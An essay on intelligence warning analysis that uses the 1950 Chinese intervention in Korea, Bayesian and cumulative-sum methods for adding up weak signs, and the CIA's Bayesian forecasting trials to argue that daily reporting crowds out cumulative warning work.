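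The summer dates show the value of filing by occurrence more clearly. On 1 September, American codebreakers reported that the Chinese 13th Army Group had moved its headquarters from Guangzhou, in the far south, to Dandong between 19 and 26 August. The same report placed part of the 42nd Army in north-western Manchuria by 24 July. Filing these moves by date of occurrence shows that they were stages of a movement that had been going on for months, whereas filing them by date of report would make them look like a single development in September. Part of the 40th Army had gone from southern China to Manchuria between 17 April and 12 June, before North Korea invaded the South. The chronology cannot explain why China sent those troops, since they can hardly have been meant to rescue North Korea from a defeat that had not yet happened.

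By mid-October, the recent news seemed reassuring. UN forces had crossed the parallel, China had not visibly responded, and the best time for it to intervene appeared to have passed. According to Grabo, in the week before the first contact the American warning committee recorded an increasing probability that China had decided against overt intervention. An analyst with a chronology would have seen that Chinese units had moved closer to the border in September, with no sign that they had left. He would not have seen that Chinese troops had since crossed into Korea, because nobody in Washington knew. He might reasonably have concluded that China could still intervene.

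The CIA had written on 8 September that some 400,000 Chinese troops were near the border or moving towards it, so lost or badly filed reports are unlikely to be the main cause of the failure. The CIA's historical staff later found that the agency had known about the threat throughout and had repeatedly misread signs of Chinese intentions. They thought this was mainly because it had misjudged Chinese and especially Soviet strategy. The estimators assumed that full-scale intervention would risk a world war and that Moscow did not want one, so they discounted the troop movements. On 3 November, after the fighting had started, they were still discounting specific reports of preparations. A better chronology could have made the evidence harder to discount, but the estimators would also have had to question their assumptions.

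Vanderpool was more severe and wrote that nobody who received the intercepts should have been surprised. Grabo had warned about such judgments because managers of collection systems tend to write afterwards as though they had reported more at the time than they had. Vanderpool's account is better than most in this respect because it gives the dates of both the codebreakers' reports and the troop movements. Those reports justified serious concern about intervention but were less clear about what the troops would do. In July, Army intelligence had thought the same units might be going to invade Taiwan.

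The pause after the first attack gave analysts another chance. Grabo believed that the Chinese waited because they needed time to prepare and wanted to draw UN forces further towards the Yalu, but acknowledged that she could not prove it. A national estimate of 6 November recognised that a powerful Chinese assault could force the UN to withdraw, though it seemed to forecast that the front would settle down for the winter. The estimate of 24 November forecast that the Chinese and North Koreans would fight holding operations and use intimidation and diplomacy to get the UN to leave. The main offensive drove UN forces back below the 38th parallel within about a month.

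This record also qualifies the claim, which Grabo repeated in 2002, that analysts using indications had correctly forecast the Chinese intervention. Some analysts probably did. In September the agencies had expected China to give North Korea some form of armed help, and a separate CIA-chaired group, also called the Watch Committee, had said that Chinese troops could enter Korea with little notice. But as Chinese troops were entering Korea, the official committee responsible for weighing the indications became more confident that China would stay out.

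## Why weak signs have to be added up

In the autumn of 1950, American estimators had plenty of reports that China was preparing to fight in Korea, and they discounted them. Reports are easier to discount one at a time. A division near the Yalu might be guarding the border, and a train heading north might be carrying replacements. Grabo wanted analysts to review such reports together. Her reasons came from experience, but psychologists and statisticians have supplied others. People tend to make too little of evidence that reaches them in small pieces, and a dozen signs that each mean almost nothing can together show that an attack is probable.

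### How people respond to evidence in small pieces

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues at the University of Michigan used urns or bags of poker chips to test how people change their minds. In one version, 70 per cent of the chips in one urn are red and 30 per cent are blue, and the other urn has the reverse. The experimenter picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The subject then says how likely it is that they came from the mostly red urn. Most people say between 70 and 80 per cent, but the correct answer is about 97 per cent.

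The calculation behind this answer starts from even odds. A red chip is 7/3 times as probable from the mostly red urn as from the other. A blue chip is equally strong evidence for the other urn, so the four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, leaving a surplus of four reds. Multiplying four factors of 7/3 gives odds of about 30 to 1, or 97 per cent. Someone who answers 75 per cent is giving odds of only 3 to 1. A surplus of little more than one red chip would justify those odds, so that person has used about a third of the evidence.

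In *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), Edwards estimated that it takes two to five observations to change people's opinions as much as one observation should. He called this "conservatism" and thought the main cause was probably difficulty in combining evidence. His subjects understood what each piece of evidence meant, but they were bad at working out what all of it meant together. By the same reasoning, an analyst could judge every report sensibly and still be much too calm about the whole set.

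*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments in which subjects were equally conservative whatever the starting probability and however much data they had, but less conservative when each chip was weaker evidence. The last result complicates the argument, because warning analysts work mostly with weak evidence. Daniel Benjamin, an economist who reviewed the later experiments in 2019, concluded that people underreact more as samples grow and can overreact to very small ones. An analyst may therefore overreact slightly to one odd report and still underreact badly to fifty.

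The Michigan researchers also tried a task closer to intelligence work, which Zlotnick described in *A Theorem for Prediction*, a 1967 article for the CIA's in-house journal. Subjects read a series of events and, after each one, judged how much more probable it was under each of five hypothetical wars than under peace. When these judgments implied odds of 19 to 1, the subjects typically gave odds of about 2 to 1 if the judgments favoured a war and about 6 to 1 if they favoured peace. They were therefore slow to accept either conclusion, but much slower to accept war.

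These figures may not carry over to an intelligence agency. Every draw from an urn is accurate and independent of the others, but outside the laboratory, reports repeat each other, some are false, and the situation changes while people are still reading about it. People who have learned to be cautious about such reports may bring that caution to an experiment where it is a mistake. People may also dislike stating extreme probabilities.

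Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter tested what happens when the early evidence is poor. In 1964 they showed people out-of-focus colour slides of ordinary subjects and slowly sharpened them. Some people started with a very blurred picture and others with a slightly blurred one, but everyone stopped at the same point, before the picture was fully clear. Those who started with the worst blur recognised about a quarter of the pictures, while those who started with the least recognised more than half. Bruner and Potter thought this was partly because people guessed from the poor view and then had trouble giving up their guess.

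Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who applied this research to intelligence, argued in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) that analysts work in conditions much like those of the experiment. Their information is ambiguous, arrives a little at a time, and comes with pressure to judge early. They can fit each new report into their existing view with a small adjustment, and no single report is enough to overturn it. Heuer thought this explained why gradual change often goes unnoticed, and why a newcomer sometimes sees what a specialist with ten years' experience has missed. He quoted the American agencies' review of their performance before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, in which analysts said they often compared the day's reports hastily with those of the day before, without considering the accumulated evidence.

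The political scientist Robert Jervis had made a similar argument about statesmen in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968). He proposed that people keep their image of another country more easily when contradictory information comes bit by bit than when it comes all at once, because each piece is small enough to ignore or treat as an exception. Jervis thought this was partly reasonable, since people have to interpret ambiguous evidence using what they already believe, and a government that rethought its policy after every odd report would never settle on one.

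All this supports rereading the file as a whole. It also gives the person who keeps the file reason for caution, because they have followed the evidence since it was least clear and may be attached to an early guess. A colleague reading the chronology for the first time might see more in it.

### The calculation

Grabo devoted a chapter of her handbook to warning from "the totality of evidence", but she relied on judgment and offered no formula. The calculations below are a formal version of her argument.

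They use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. In the form the CIA used, it is:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of an attack before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if an attack is coming than if one is not. Suppose an army cancels leave in three months out of ten when preparing to attack, and in two out of ten otherwise. A month of cancelled leave then has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 divided by 0.2, or 1.5. This is weak evidence, since armies often cancel leave for other reasons.

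Suppose also that the analyst starts with a 2 per cent probability of attack, or odds of 1 to 49. One sign with a ratio of 1.5 makes the odds 1.5 to 49, or about 3 per cent. An editor would be right to leave this out of the daily bulletin. Suppose eleven more signs of the same strength arrive over the next few months. If the analyst goes back to 2 per cent for each sign, he will get about 3 per cent every time. If he starts each calculation from the previous result, the probability passes 50 per cent with the tenth sign and reaches about 73 per cent with the twelfth.

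Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. Each sign then has a weight of about 0.41, and the analyst needs a total of about 3.9 to get from 2 per cent to even odds.

The table shows how much the answer depends on what the twelve signs really are. Every row starts from 2 per cent.

| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| One sign with a ratio of 1.5 | 1.5 | 3% |
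| Twelve independent signs | 130 | 73% |
| Twelve signs that amount to only four independent ones | 5.1 | 9% |
| Twelve signs for, six equally strong signs against | 11.4 | 19% |
| Twelve signs seen out of forty the analyst could have seen | 3.1 | 6% |
| Twelve signs whose true ratio is 1.2 | 8.9 | 15% |
| Twelve signs whose true ratio is 2 | 4,096 | 99% |

### What can go wrong with the sum

Multiplying the ratios together is correct only if the signs are independent of one another, apart from their shared link to a possible attack. A large exercise, for example, can also link them, because it too requires fuel, trains and reservists. An analyst who has already seen the trains should not be very surprised to see the fuel, whether or not an attack is coming, so the fuel adds little evidence of one. If his twelve signs amount to only four independent ones, the probability of attack is about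 9 per cent.

Counting repeated reports of the same thing separately is an even simpler mistake. According to Zlotnick, agents and refugees had made more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba by 1962, and aerial photographs had confirmed none of them. An analyst who treated them as 200 independent signs, each with a ratio of only 1.1, would multiply the odds by about 190 million. The CIA's rule in its first trial was to count events instead of reports, and to combine items that were too closely related to count separately. A series of photographs showing progress on one anti-aircraft missile site counted as one item, and so did a series of broadcasts on one propaganda theme.

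Contrary signs have to be added too. Six contrary signs, each as strong as the alarming ones, reduce the 73 per cent to about 19 per cent. A file containing only the alarming signs would still give 73 per cent.

The absence of a sign is also evidence, provided that the analyst would have noticed the sign. In the leave example, an army that is preparing to attack makes no change to its leave arrangements in seven months out of ten, and an army that is not preparing makes no change in eight. A month without a change therefore has a ratio of 7/8, which is slight evidence against an attack. Suppose the analyst could have seen forty signs of this kind and saw twelve. In peaceful conditions he would have expected about eight. The twenty-eight absences cancel most of the effect of the twelve signs, and the probability of an attack is only about 6 per cent.

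The result is also very sensitive to the ratio. Few analysts could say with confidence whether a cancelled leave deserves 1.2, 1.5 or 2, yet across twelve signs the choice moves the answer from 15 to 99 per cent. The starting probability matters too. With twelve independent signs of 1.5, an analyst who starts at 0.2 per cent reaches 21 per cent, and one who starts at 10 per cent reaches 94 per cent. Zlotnick recommended running the calculation several times with different figures, which seems the right way to use it, since the 73 per cent is not very reliable. A much safer conclusion is that an analyst who discards each sign after judging it will miss whatever the signs show together.

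Accurate evidence can count against one explanation without helping the analyst choose between the others. In his 1970 paper *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick discussed a great power that threatens a small neighbour and eventually invades. The analyst considers whether the great power will invade, apply extreme pressure without using force, or do neither. Early threats and alerts make it hard to believe that nothing serious is happening, but they fit pressure about as well as invasion.

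Suppose, using invented figures, that the analyst starts with a probability of 5 per cent for invasion, 15 per cent for a pressure campaign and 80 per cent for neither. The probability that troops move to the border is 90 per cent before an invasion, 80 per cent during a pressure campaign and 10 per cent otherwise. At the start, a troop movement has a likelihood ratio of more than 4 in favour of invasion. But if earlier signs have already ruled out "neither", the probability of invasion has risen to 25 per cent, and the same movement has a ratio of only 9/8, which raises the probability to about 27 per cent. More troop movements of the same kind will not help much. The analyst now needs signs that distinguish an invasion from a pressure campaign, such as costly preparations that the adversary is trying to hide, since hidden preparations add nothing to a threat.

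Zlotnick thought experienced analysts would recognise this. They remembered evidence that had looked ambiguous near the climax of a crisis and looked obvious afterwards.

Evidence can also lose value over time. In the summer of 1962 Soviet leaders publicly promised that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an analyst who believed them should not have relied on the promise indefinitely, because governments change their minds. Zlotnick saw that analysts would have to reassess old evidence from time to time, which is fairly close to Grabo's continuing review. Different kinds of evidence probably lose value at different rates, since a government can drop a promise faster than it can move a fuel depot.

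Actions by the analyst's own side need different treatment. President Kennedy warned several times in 1962 that the United States would take a grave view of strategic missiles in Cuba. He hoped to discourage the Soviet Union from sending them, so the analyst had to judge directly how the warnings would affect Moscow. An analyst working mechanically might instead have raised the odds of missiles, reasoning that Kennedy was more likely to give such warnings if missiles were coming.

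### Detecting a small shift

Statisticians met a similar problem in factories, where an inspector has to detect that a machine has gone slightly out of adjustment from measurements that vary even when it is working properly. With the usual chart, the inspector judges each measurement alone and acts when one falls more than three standard deviations (a measure of ordinary random variation) from normal. If the average shifts by one standard deviation, each new measurement has only about a 2.3 per cent chance of crossing the nearer limit, so the inspector takes about 44 measurements on average to detect the shift.

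In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total, now known as a cumulative sum chart. To detect an increase, the inspector calculates:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the latest measurement, in standard deviations above normal, and Sₜ₋₁ is the previous total. The inspector subtracts an allowance, k, each time so that ordinary variation does not build up, and never lets the total fall below zero. He acts when the total exceeds a threshold, h. For detecting a shift of one standard deviation, k is usually half that shift, 0.5, and h is often 5. He can keep a second total to detect a decrease in the same way.

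After such a shift, each measurement adds 0.5 to the total on average, so the total reaches the threshold after about 10 measurements, compared with about 44 for the ordinary chart to detect the shift. The inspector also gets fewer false alarms. When nothing is wrong, he gets one about every 465 measurements with both totals running, compared with one about every 370 with the ordinary chart.

This method is closely related to Bayes' theorem. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, the amount added each time, x minus 0.5, is exactly the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a shift of one standard deviation. The inspector adds up weak evidence the same way the analyst does. The twelve signs in the earlier example add up to 4.87, just short of the threshold of 5.

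Because Page's chart resets the total at zero, a long quiet period does not delay the next alarm. A Bayesian analyst who multiplied his odds through ten quiet years, by contrast, would become so sure of peace that he would need a great many signs to change his mind. The reset suits a problem in which the adversary may decide to attack at any time.

The ordinary chart detects large changes slightly faster. It takes about 2 measurements on average to detect a shift of three standard deviations, compared with about 2.6 for the cumulative chart. Something similar may be true of warning, since the file of earlier reports adds little in a crisis as sudden as Hungary in 1956.

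An intelligence agency could use Page's method directly for something it counts regularly, such as submarines at sea or trains at a border crossing. It would need to know the normal level first, and successive counts would have to be largely independent. It has no such numbers for General Clay's feeling that the Soviet attitude had changed.

### The CIA's trials

If people judge single pieces of evidence well but combine them badly, the obvious remedy is to have a machine combine their judgments. Edwards proposed such systems, and the CIA began studying the idea in 1967. The analyst would give a likelihood ratio for each new item, and a computer would update the odds.

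In an early test, the agency's Office of Current Intelligence replayed the months before the Cuban missile crisis. Zlotnick reported that the office set odds, as of January 1962, of 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union shipping strategic missiles to Cuba, then went through the evidence in order. The odds against fell to 3 to 1 by mid-September and were even by the end of the first week of October. The calculation agreed with the actual estimate of September 1962, which had considered the missiles unlikely, but it also showed the odds shifting quickly.

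The individual items shifted the odds only modestly. One was a set of reports that Cubans had hinted at something important in September, including a remark that Cuba would become the buckle in the belt of bases around the Soviet Union. The testers gave it a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and a reliability of 0.5. They used the reliability as an exponent, which reduced the ratio to about 1.2. Another item, on friction between Cuba and the Soviet Union, lowered the odds by almost as much.

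American collection on Cuba had been massive, but the testers had surprisingly few items left after they combined related reports. All the evidence from January to early October gave a combined ratio of about 10. Zlotnick acknowledged that the starting odds, which were partly a guess, would often dominate the result. He suggested that analysts might do better to report how far the odds had shifted than to defend the final figure.

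In 1968 the CIA replayed the Chinese intervention in Korea, this time with three competing hypotheses, according to *Bayes Theorem at the CIA* (2020). The weakness of such replays is that the testers know what happened. This probably sometimes affects the numbers they choose, even if they try to reconstruct how analysts saw the evidence at the time.

The agency tried the method on the Sino-Soviet border dispute while the outcome was still unknown. In August 1969 several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably launch a major attack on China within a month. Fisk's 1972 article *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* reports that on 30 August six senior analysts from six CIA offices each estimated the probability of an attack in September. Their estimates were 20, 85, 25, 40, 35 and 20 per cent.

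Each week in September, the analysts gave a new intuitive estimate and also followed the Bayesian procedure. Each analyst listed the events from the past week that had affected his opinion, which could include things that had not happened, such as the absence of a call-up of Soviet reservists. The organisers merged the lists and tried to remove overlaps. Every analyst then estimated how likely each event was to have occurred, how likely it would be if an attack was coming, and how likely it would be if not. The organisers used these answers to calculate a revised probability of attack for each analyst, which became his starting point for the following week.

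The Soviet Union did not attack. For five of the six analysts, the Bayesian estimates had always been lower than the intuitive ones, so an official would have done better to follow the calculation. For the sixth, Analyst B, who had started at 85 per cent, the Bayesian estimates were always higher and therefore worse.

This is weak evidence that the method forecasts better. It concerns one question with one outcome, and the six analysts rated the same list of events, so their results are not six separate tests. Because there was no attack, any procedure that lowered the estimates would have looked good. Halving every intuitive estimate, for example, would have beaten all six analysts. Advocates of the method believed that the Bayesian estimates would have been higher than the intuitive ones if an attack had been coming, but the September 1969 case could not test this.

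Fisk also described the hypothesis inconsistently, in one place as an attempt to destroy China's nuclear capabilities, in another as a major offensive and in a third as a nuclear attack. These events have different probabilities. If the analysts were similarly unclear about which one they were estimating, this could account for some of the gap between 20 and 85 per cent.

Fisk wrote that nobody could say categorically that the method forecast better, and that its clearer benefit was as a kind of accounting system. Before the trial, analysts had accused each other of ignoring crucial facts, with no record to settle the argument. Afterwards anyone could see that Analyst B had considered the Soviet premier's visit to Peking irrelevant, while Analyst E had considered it a profound sign that there would be no war. The trial did not show which of them was right about the visit, but their colleagues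 at least knew what the disagreement was about. Analysts C and E wrote that the exchange of views had been useful.

The CIA's Office of Political Research later used the method in regular reports. Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, described three series. One covered a possible North Vietnamese offensive in the dry season of 1974. Another, begun in the summer of 1974, covered possible Sino-Soviet hostilities, and the third, which ran from the autumn of 1974 to June 1976, covered possible Arab-Israeli hostilities. Analysts submitted items they thought relevant, a coordinator combined them into one list, and each analyst rated the items independently. The submissions overlapped surprisingly little. Different offices had evidently noticed different fragments, and the combined list let every analyst see them all.

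In Schweitzer's worked example, the Israeli finance minister says that the nation's economy is in a situation of war and scarcity. An analyst thinks there is a 99 per cent chance of such a statement if Israel is planning to attack Syria within thirty days, and an 80 per cent chance if it is not. The statement raises the probability of an attack from 10 to 12 per cent. But if the minister repeated it every week for twelve weeks, and the analyst counted each repetition as new evidence, the probability would reach about 59 per cent, even though all the evidence came from one minister. Schweitzer's office told its analysts to rate only one item when several overlapped.

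One advantage Schweitzer listed was that every item could add its weight systematically. Several small items could outweigh a large one, and the latest or most visible report did not dominate. The calculated probabilities also moved away from 50 per cent faster and further than the analysts' informal opinions, as Edwards's experiments would suggest. Most of the analysts found this unsettling at first but said they later agreed with the result.

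None of the hostilities happened during the periods studied, so this was another set of correct forecasts of peace. Schweitzer acknowledged that it was difficult to know how well the method predicted until it had been tested on a real attack. The North Vietnamese series covered the year before the offensive that ended the war. Zlotnick had already explained that such tests were slow because the situation usually changes little from one week to the next. Researchers would need many live trials to collect even a few surprises, and a few would not be enough to judge the method.

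The reports also took three days or more to produce, which Schweitzer considered too slow for a crisis. A few analysts adjusted their figures to get the result they wanted, until the office stopped putting names on the Bayesian charts.

When a series ran for months, its earlier evidence might no longer apply, because the question was always about the next thirty days. The office therefore dropped older evaluations and recalculated each time from a fixed span of recent evidence. This removed outdated evidence, but also some of the evidence Grabo most wanted to keep. With a two-month span, the doubtful March report about the flatcars would have dropped out of the calculation before the attaché saw them in June.

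## Why daily reporting crowds out warning work

The CIA's Bayesian series gave analysts a way to add up two months of evidence. They still needed time to review that evidence, and Grabo thought most current intelligence analysts did not have it. Some of the causes she gave apply only in a crisis, and others apply all year. The year-round causes probably do more harm, because an analyst who has no file when a crisis begins is unlikely to build one during it.

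### The flood of paper in a crisis

In a developing crisis, collectors send more of everything, including kinds of material that analysts rarely see. According to Grabo, a tenfold increase in the items an analyst ought to do something about was by no means unusual. If an analyst normally receives 40 reports a day and spends five minutes on each, reading them takes a little over three hours and leaves time for writing and maintaining the file. Ten times as many reports would take more than 33 hours. In fourteen hours of nothing but reading, he would get through 168 of the 400.

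Grabo described analysts close to exhaustion who remembered an item from weeks before and knew it was relevant to their current work, but lacked the time or energy to go back to it. They also lost touch with each other, so one might never learn that a colleague had already done the research he needed.

Many incoming reports may not be worth reading. Grabo estimates that in the summer of 1950 analysts probably spent well over half their time on fabricated or otherwise false reports about Chinese plans. Collectors later dropped most of the sources of these reports. Better filtering can therefore relieve some of the pressure without adding analysts, although a strict filter might also have stopped the doubtful March report about the flatcars.

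Some critical signs apparently never reached senior officials before the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, partly because so much material was coming in. Grabo thought errors of judgment were probably a more important reason.

Superiors also ask for more briefings, analyses and quick estimates just as the reports pile up, and an analyst can hardly tell a senior official to wait while he rereads earlier reports. McManis (1983), in *Situation Report on Warning*, described similar pressure in ordinary times. He was the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, the official responsible for how the agencies as a whole handled warning. In his view, policymakers did not consciously ask analysts to report every event, but they kept asking about the latest one, so analysts became defensive and made sure they had an answer ready.

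Some of the demand for daily reporting comes from inside the agencies. Grabo repeated an observation that much of their effort in recent years had gone into exchanging information with other intelligence staff, or preparing briefings for them, rather than informing higher officials. If so, the agencies could have recovered some time without refusing policymakers' requests. She gave no figures for the time involved.

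### Research on subjects with a steady flow of data

American agencies organised their research around recognised subjects such as enemy units, weapons development, economic production and foreign policy, and reports on each arrived more or less continuously. An analyst who covered tank production always had new figures to study and another paper to write.

Signs of an attack go to different desks, where each may look like a minor oddity. One might be a railway order, another a cancelled state visit, and a third an unfamiliar military term in a defector's account. The signs are even harder to connect when they come from two parts of the world, because the analysts who receive them may have no reason to talk to each other.

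Grabo found that senior officials and inexperienced analysts both assumed someone else was doing the cumulative analysis. The officials thought it happened somewhere between the desk analyst and themselves, while the analysts thought it happened somewhere above them. She wrote that an official who assumed this work was being done would usually be wrong.

This cause has less to do with daily reporting than the others do. If an agency stopped publishing its bulletin, the tank analyst would probably spend the extra time on tanks. A manager who wants a warning file has to both assign someone to keep it and protect that person from the daily deadline.

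### Careers and the quiet file

By Grabo's account, the best minds in intelligence moved on from warning to estimates, management, policy jobs or military commands, or left for private law practice. She thought good analysts would not stay long in work that gave them little chance to publish, and that much of the time warning work did not need them anyway.

The WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed after the agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, found a similar incentive in analysis generally. It reported in 2005 that managers and analysts were frustrated because they could not set aside time for long-term research. Agencies often rewarded analysts for the number of pieces they produced rather than for depth or quality. Under such a system, an analyst who spends a week rereading old reports and finds nothing has no output to show.

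Readers' attention also helps daily reporting crowd out warning work. Grabo noticed that sensational reports from doubtful sources often circulated widely because they were short and simple. Military attachés were surprised to learn that their first-hand observations had received less attention at home than low-level reports they considered demonstrably false.

Managers find it hard to correct any of this because real crises are rare. Grabo estimated that things are fairly normal about 95 per cent of the time, so an analyst who received no current information and reported every day that the situation was normal would usually be right. His manager could not tell from that record whether he had studied the file.

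Grabo also thought that a real warning crisis might come only twice a decade. If crises arrive at random at that rate, a manager who runs an office for two years has about a 67 per cent chance of never seeing one. Most managers would leave without having needed the file, and those who cut it would look efficient.

Even successful warnings are hard to count. Jack Davis pointed out in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (2002) that neither the CIA's analytic directorate nor its critics kept a scorecard of strategic warnings that had worked. The daily bulletin, by contrast, has a visible record of publication and, usually, readers who comment on it.

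### Faster collection

In 1971 James Schlesinger, then at the White House budget office, reviewed the American intelligence agencies for President Nixon. According to the CIA's *A Look Back … The Landmark Schlesinger Report, 1971*, his report was the first to examine how technical collection, such as satellite photography, was affecting them. He complained that intelligence had become much larger and more expensive without a matching improvement in what officials received. He was mainly concerned with how the government managed its spending on collection, but he also identified a problem that later critics of daily reporting would describe, which was that the agencies' ability to gather information had improved faster than their ability to use it.

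According to McManis, analysts once had to rely on their knowledge of a subject to estimate what might happen, because information was fragmentary and a request for confirmation took weeks or months. They kept their own files in shoeboxes. By 1983 they could quickly ask for another sensor to confirm or add to a report, so they had less reason to make a judgment. The agencies had also moved the records into large databases, and analysts often lost control of them or could not access them. Some analysts rebuilt parts of the databases for themselves, which produced duplicate and inconsistent records.

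McManis's memory of "limited and manageable inputs" makes the old days sound rather better than they were. Analysts in 1950 spent the summer reading false reports about China, and Grabo's complaints about late reports show that slow collection caused problems too. McManis's stronger point is that an analyst who can get a new photograph tomorrow may put off deciding what last month's photographs mean.

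The Church Committee, a Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies, had reached a similar conclusion in 1976. It found that the CIA's analytic directorate spent much of its effort on current reporting, in response to officials' demands for more coverage of more subjects. The committee called the result the "current events" syndrome. It also described "incremental analysis", the same focus on the latest reports that analysts had admitted to after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war.

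This is almost exactly Grabo's complaint, and it comes from people with no warning office to defend. But the evidence is mostly testimony. The committee relied on the opinion of some observers for its claim that the syndrome had damaged crisis warning.

By the 1990s analysts were also competing with television. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that round-the-clock news and the internet had increased the pressure to send officials new reports faster. Analysts tried to add context to what officials had already seen. The commissioners thought the analysts' culture had been becoming less like a university's and more like a newsroom's.

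### How much time was left

Few of these accounts contain numbers. One exception is the anthropologist Rob Johnston's *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (2005), which drew on 489 interviews, along with observation and focus groups. One analyst told Johnston that the share of their time available for long-term work had fallen from 60 per cent to between 20 and 25 per cent over about fifteen years.

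This is one person's recollection, and people's jobs change over fifteen years. But Johnston heard related complaints from others, including a complaint that colleagues had confused writing with analysing. His interviewees generally saw the daily production cycle as their agencies' normal business.

In a January 2003 paper, *Strategic Warning: If Surprise Is Inevitable, What Role for Analysis?*, Davis wrote that the CIA had kept a rough balance between tactical and strategic warning at least through the 1980s. The staff cuts of the 1990s seemed to fall much more heavily on strategic and in-depth work than on current support. After the attacks of 2001, intelligence leaders moved another sizeable share of analysts into tactical warning, which he considered an understandable first response.

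The Church Committee's 1976 report and McManis's 1983 article both describe a serious imbalance during the years Davis remembered as balanced. His definitions explain some of the difference. He acknowledged reaching the rough balance by defining both sides generously, counting all event reporting and crisis support as tactical warning and all research and estimates as strategic warning.

Grabo's warning file does not fit neatly into this division. Davis used "strategic warning" to mean describing general dangers long before there are signs of a particular attack. Searching six months of reports for one army's preparations would be closer to what he called tactical warning. An agency could therefore have put half its analysts on research papers and half on daily events, the balance Davis wanted, without anyone keeping a warning file.

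India's nuclear tests of May 1998 surprised American intelligence agencies, and Davis summarised the two reviews that followed. Admiral David Jeremiah acknowledged that cuts after the Cold War had limited strategic warning. The CIA's inspector general reported in 1999 that pressure to be fast, concise and decisive kept analysts from using slower methods to test their assumptions. This suggests that extra staff would not be enough if managers still expected the same kind of paper.

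The 9/11 Commission gave an example of how scarce such staff had become. In July 2001 the CIA's Counterterrorist Center created a branch for strategic assessments of al-Qaeda and similar threats, but the branch's head did not start work until 10 September. The center's staff regarded permission to add about ten analysts as a major bureaucratic victory, and then had trouble finding them.

### Davis's proposals

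Davis wanted the agencies to expand strategic warning quickly, with more analysts, better training, career incentives and continuous attention from senior managers. He also wanted them to judge warning by whether it limited damage, not whether it predicted an event. A government well prepared for a general threat may suffer less from a surprise attack than an unprepared government that knows the attack is coming.

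Because thorough warning work takes many people, he proposed choosing subjects carefully, generally favouring the most damaging threats over the most likely ones. Analysts would start by asking the officials they served which developments worried them most. Officials would also help choose the indicators and monitor them. When the indicators reached a worrying level, the officials would recognise some of their own reasoning in the warning and be more ready to act on it.

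Letting officials choose most of the subjects could make warning easier to ignore in one respect, since they may not worry about a danger they have never considered. Davis recognized this problem and insisted that analysts must still point out dangers officials were overlooking. He also expected analysts to choose more of the subjects once they had gained officials' confidence.

He would have given most of the work to the ordinary analytic offices, with specialised staffs supporting them. Analysts in those offices had colleagues who knew the subject, better databases and contacts with policymakers. He acknowledged that this revived the old danger that current work could drive out research, whether because managers ordered it or because of the way careers worked. He said leaders should "get the word out" that they did not want one kind of work done at the expense of the other.

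An instruction to value research seems too weak to help an analyst whose next promotion depends on daily items. By Davis's own account, the CIA's official doctrine already made every analyst a warning officer, yet managers still cut strategic work first. Judging by Johnston's figures, a more practical test would be to count the hours analysts spend each week on older material.

### The case for daily reporting

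Officials have good reason to want current intelligence. They have to answer a foreign government today or decide whether to move a ship tonight, and a careful paper that arrives next month will not help them. Davis mentioned an analyst turned policy official who thought her former colleagues did not understand that officials postpone decisions for many reasons, but never to wait for an intelligence paper.

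Daily work also gives analysts access to the people they may one day have to warn. An official who has found an analyst's reports accurate for a year has some reason to listen when that analyst raises an alarm. McManis thought a phone call from the head of the CIA to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs would always carry more weight than a formal memorandum sent to many readers. The agencies' one official warning document, the alert memorandum, had a bad reputation and had fallen into disuse.

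On 15 November 1950, about ten days before the main Chinese offensive in the Korean War, the committee that weighed the indications reached a judgment that Grabo considered a substantial warning of major intervention. She wrote that nobody, then or later, could say who had read it or how many had believed it. The judgment might have had more effect if a well-known briefer had delivered it to the president every morning for a week.

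Davis cited the 1996 judgment of a federal commission on intelligence that analysts so distant from officials that their work was ignored were a greater problem than analysts so close that they bent their conclusions.

Regular warning reports can have the opposite problem. One senior policymaker complained to the intelligence community about what he saw as a bureaucratic need to warn just to meet weekly deadlines and quotas. A separate warning publication can therefore develop the same faults as a daily bulletin, and senior officials are less likely to read it.

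Access to officials does not guarantee that they will act, however. Davis thought that, before September 2001, the agencies had clearly warned of a major al-Qaeda attack and that officials had believed them. The officials still did not take measures to match the warning. The 9/11 Commission judged the analysis more harshly, concluding that the government had not really tried the methods it had developed since Pearl Harbor for detecting a surprise attack. Both could be right, because Davis was writing about a general warning that the threat was high and rising, while those methods required a systematic search for signs of particular plans.

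A trusted daily report can also make a mistake more convincing. The WMD Commission found that the president's daily briefs and similar reports on Iraq, with their striking headlines and constant repetition, gave the impression that many reports confirmed each other when there were very few sources. Readers were therefore prone to the same double counting that Schweitzer's office had warned its analysts about.

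Access to officials is therefore a good reason to deliver warnings through analysts they already read, but a much weaker reason for those analysts to spend nearly all their time on the daily report. An analyst could write for the report two days a week and maintain the file on the other three, if managers accepted fewer items and did not take those three days back whenever the news was busy.

### Signs of change since 2025

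There is little public evidence that the balance has improved, and one recent decision suggests the opposite. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced deep staff cuts in her office and the closure of its Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the long-range *Global Trends* reports. Her office accused the group of pursuing a political agenda, so the closure was not simply a choice in favour of daily reporting. Because the group looked decades ahead and did not keep warning files, its closure is also evidence about long-range research more than about the work Grabo described.

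Automation could have a larger effect. In June 2025 Frank Whitworth, who then ran the agency that analyses satellite imagery for the US government, said it had begun to issue some reports that software produced from a template without human involvement. If software takes over routine items, analysts could in principle spend the saved time on older material, but his announcement did not show that they were doing so.

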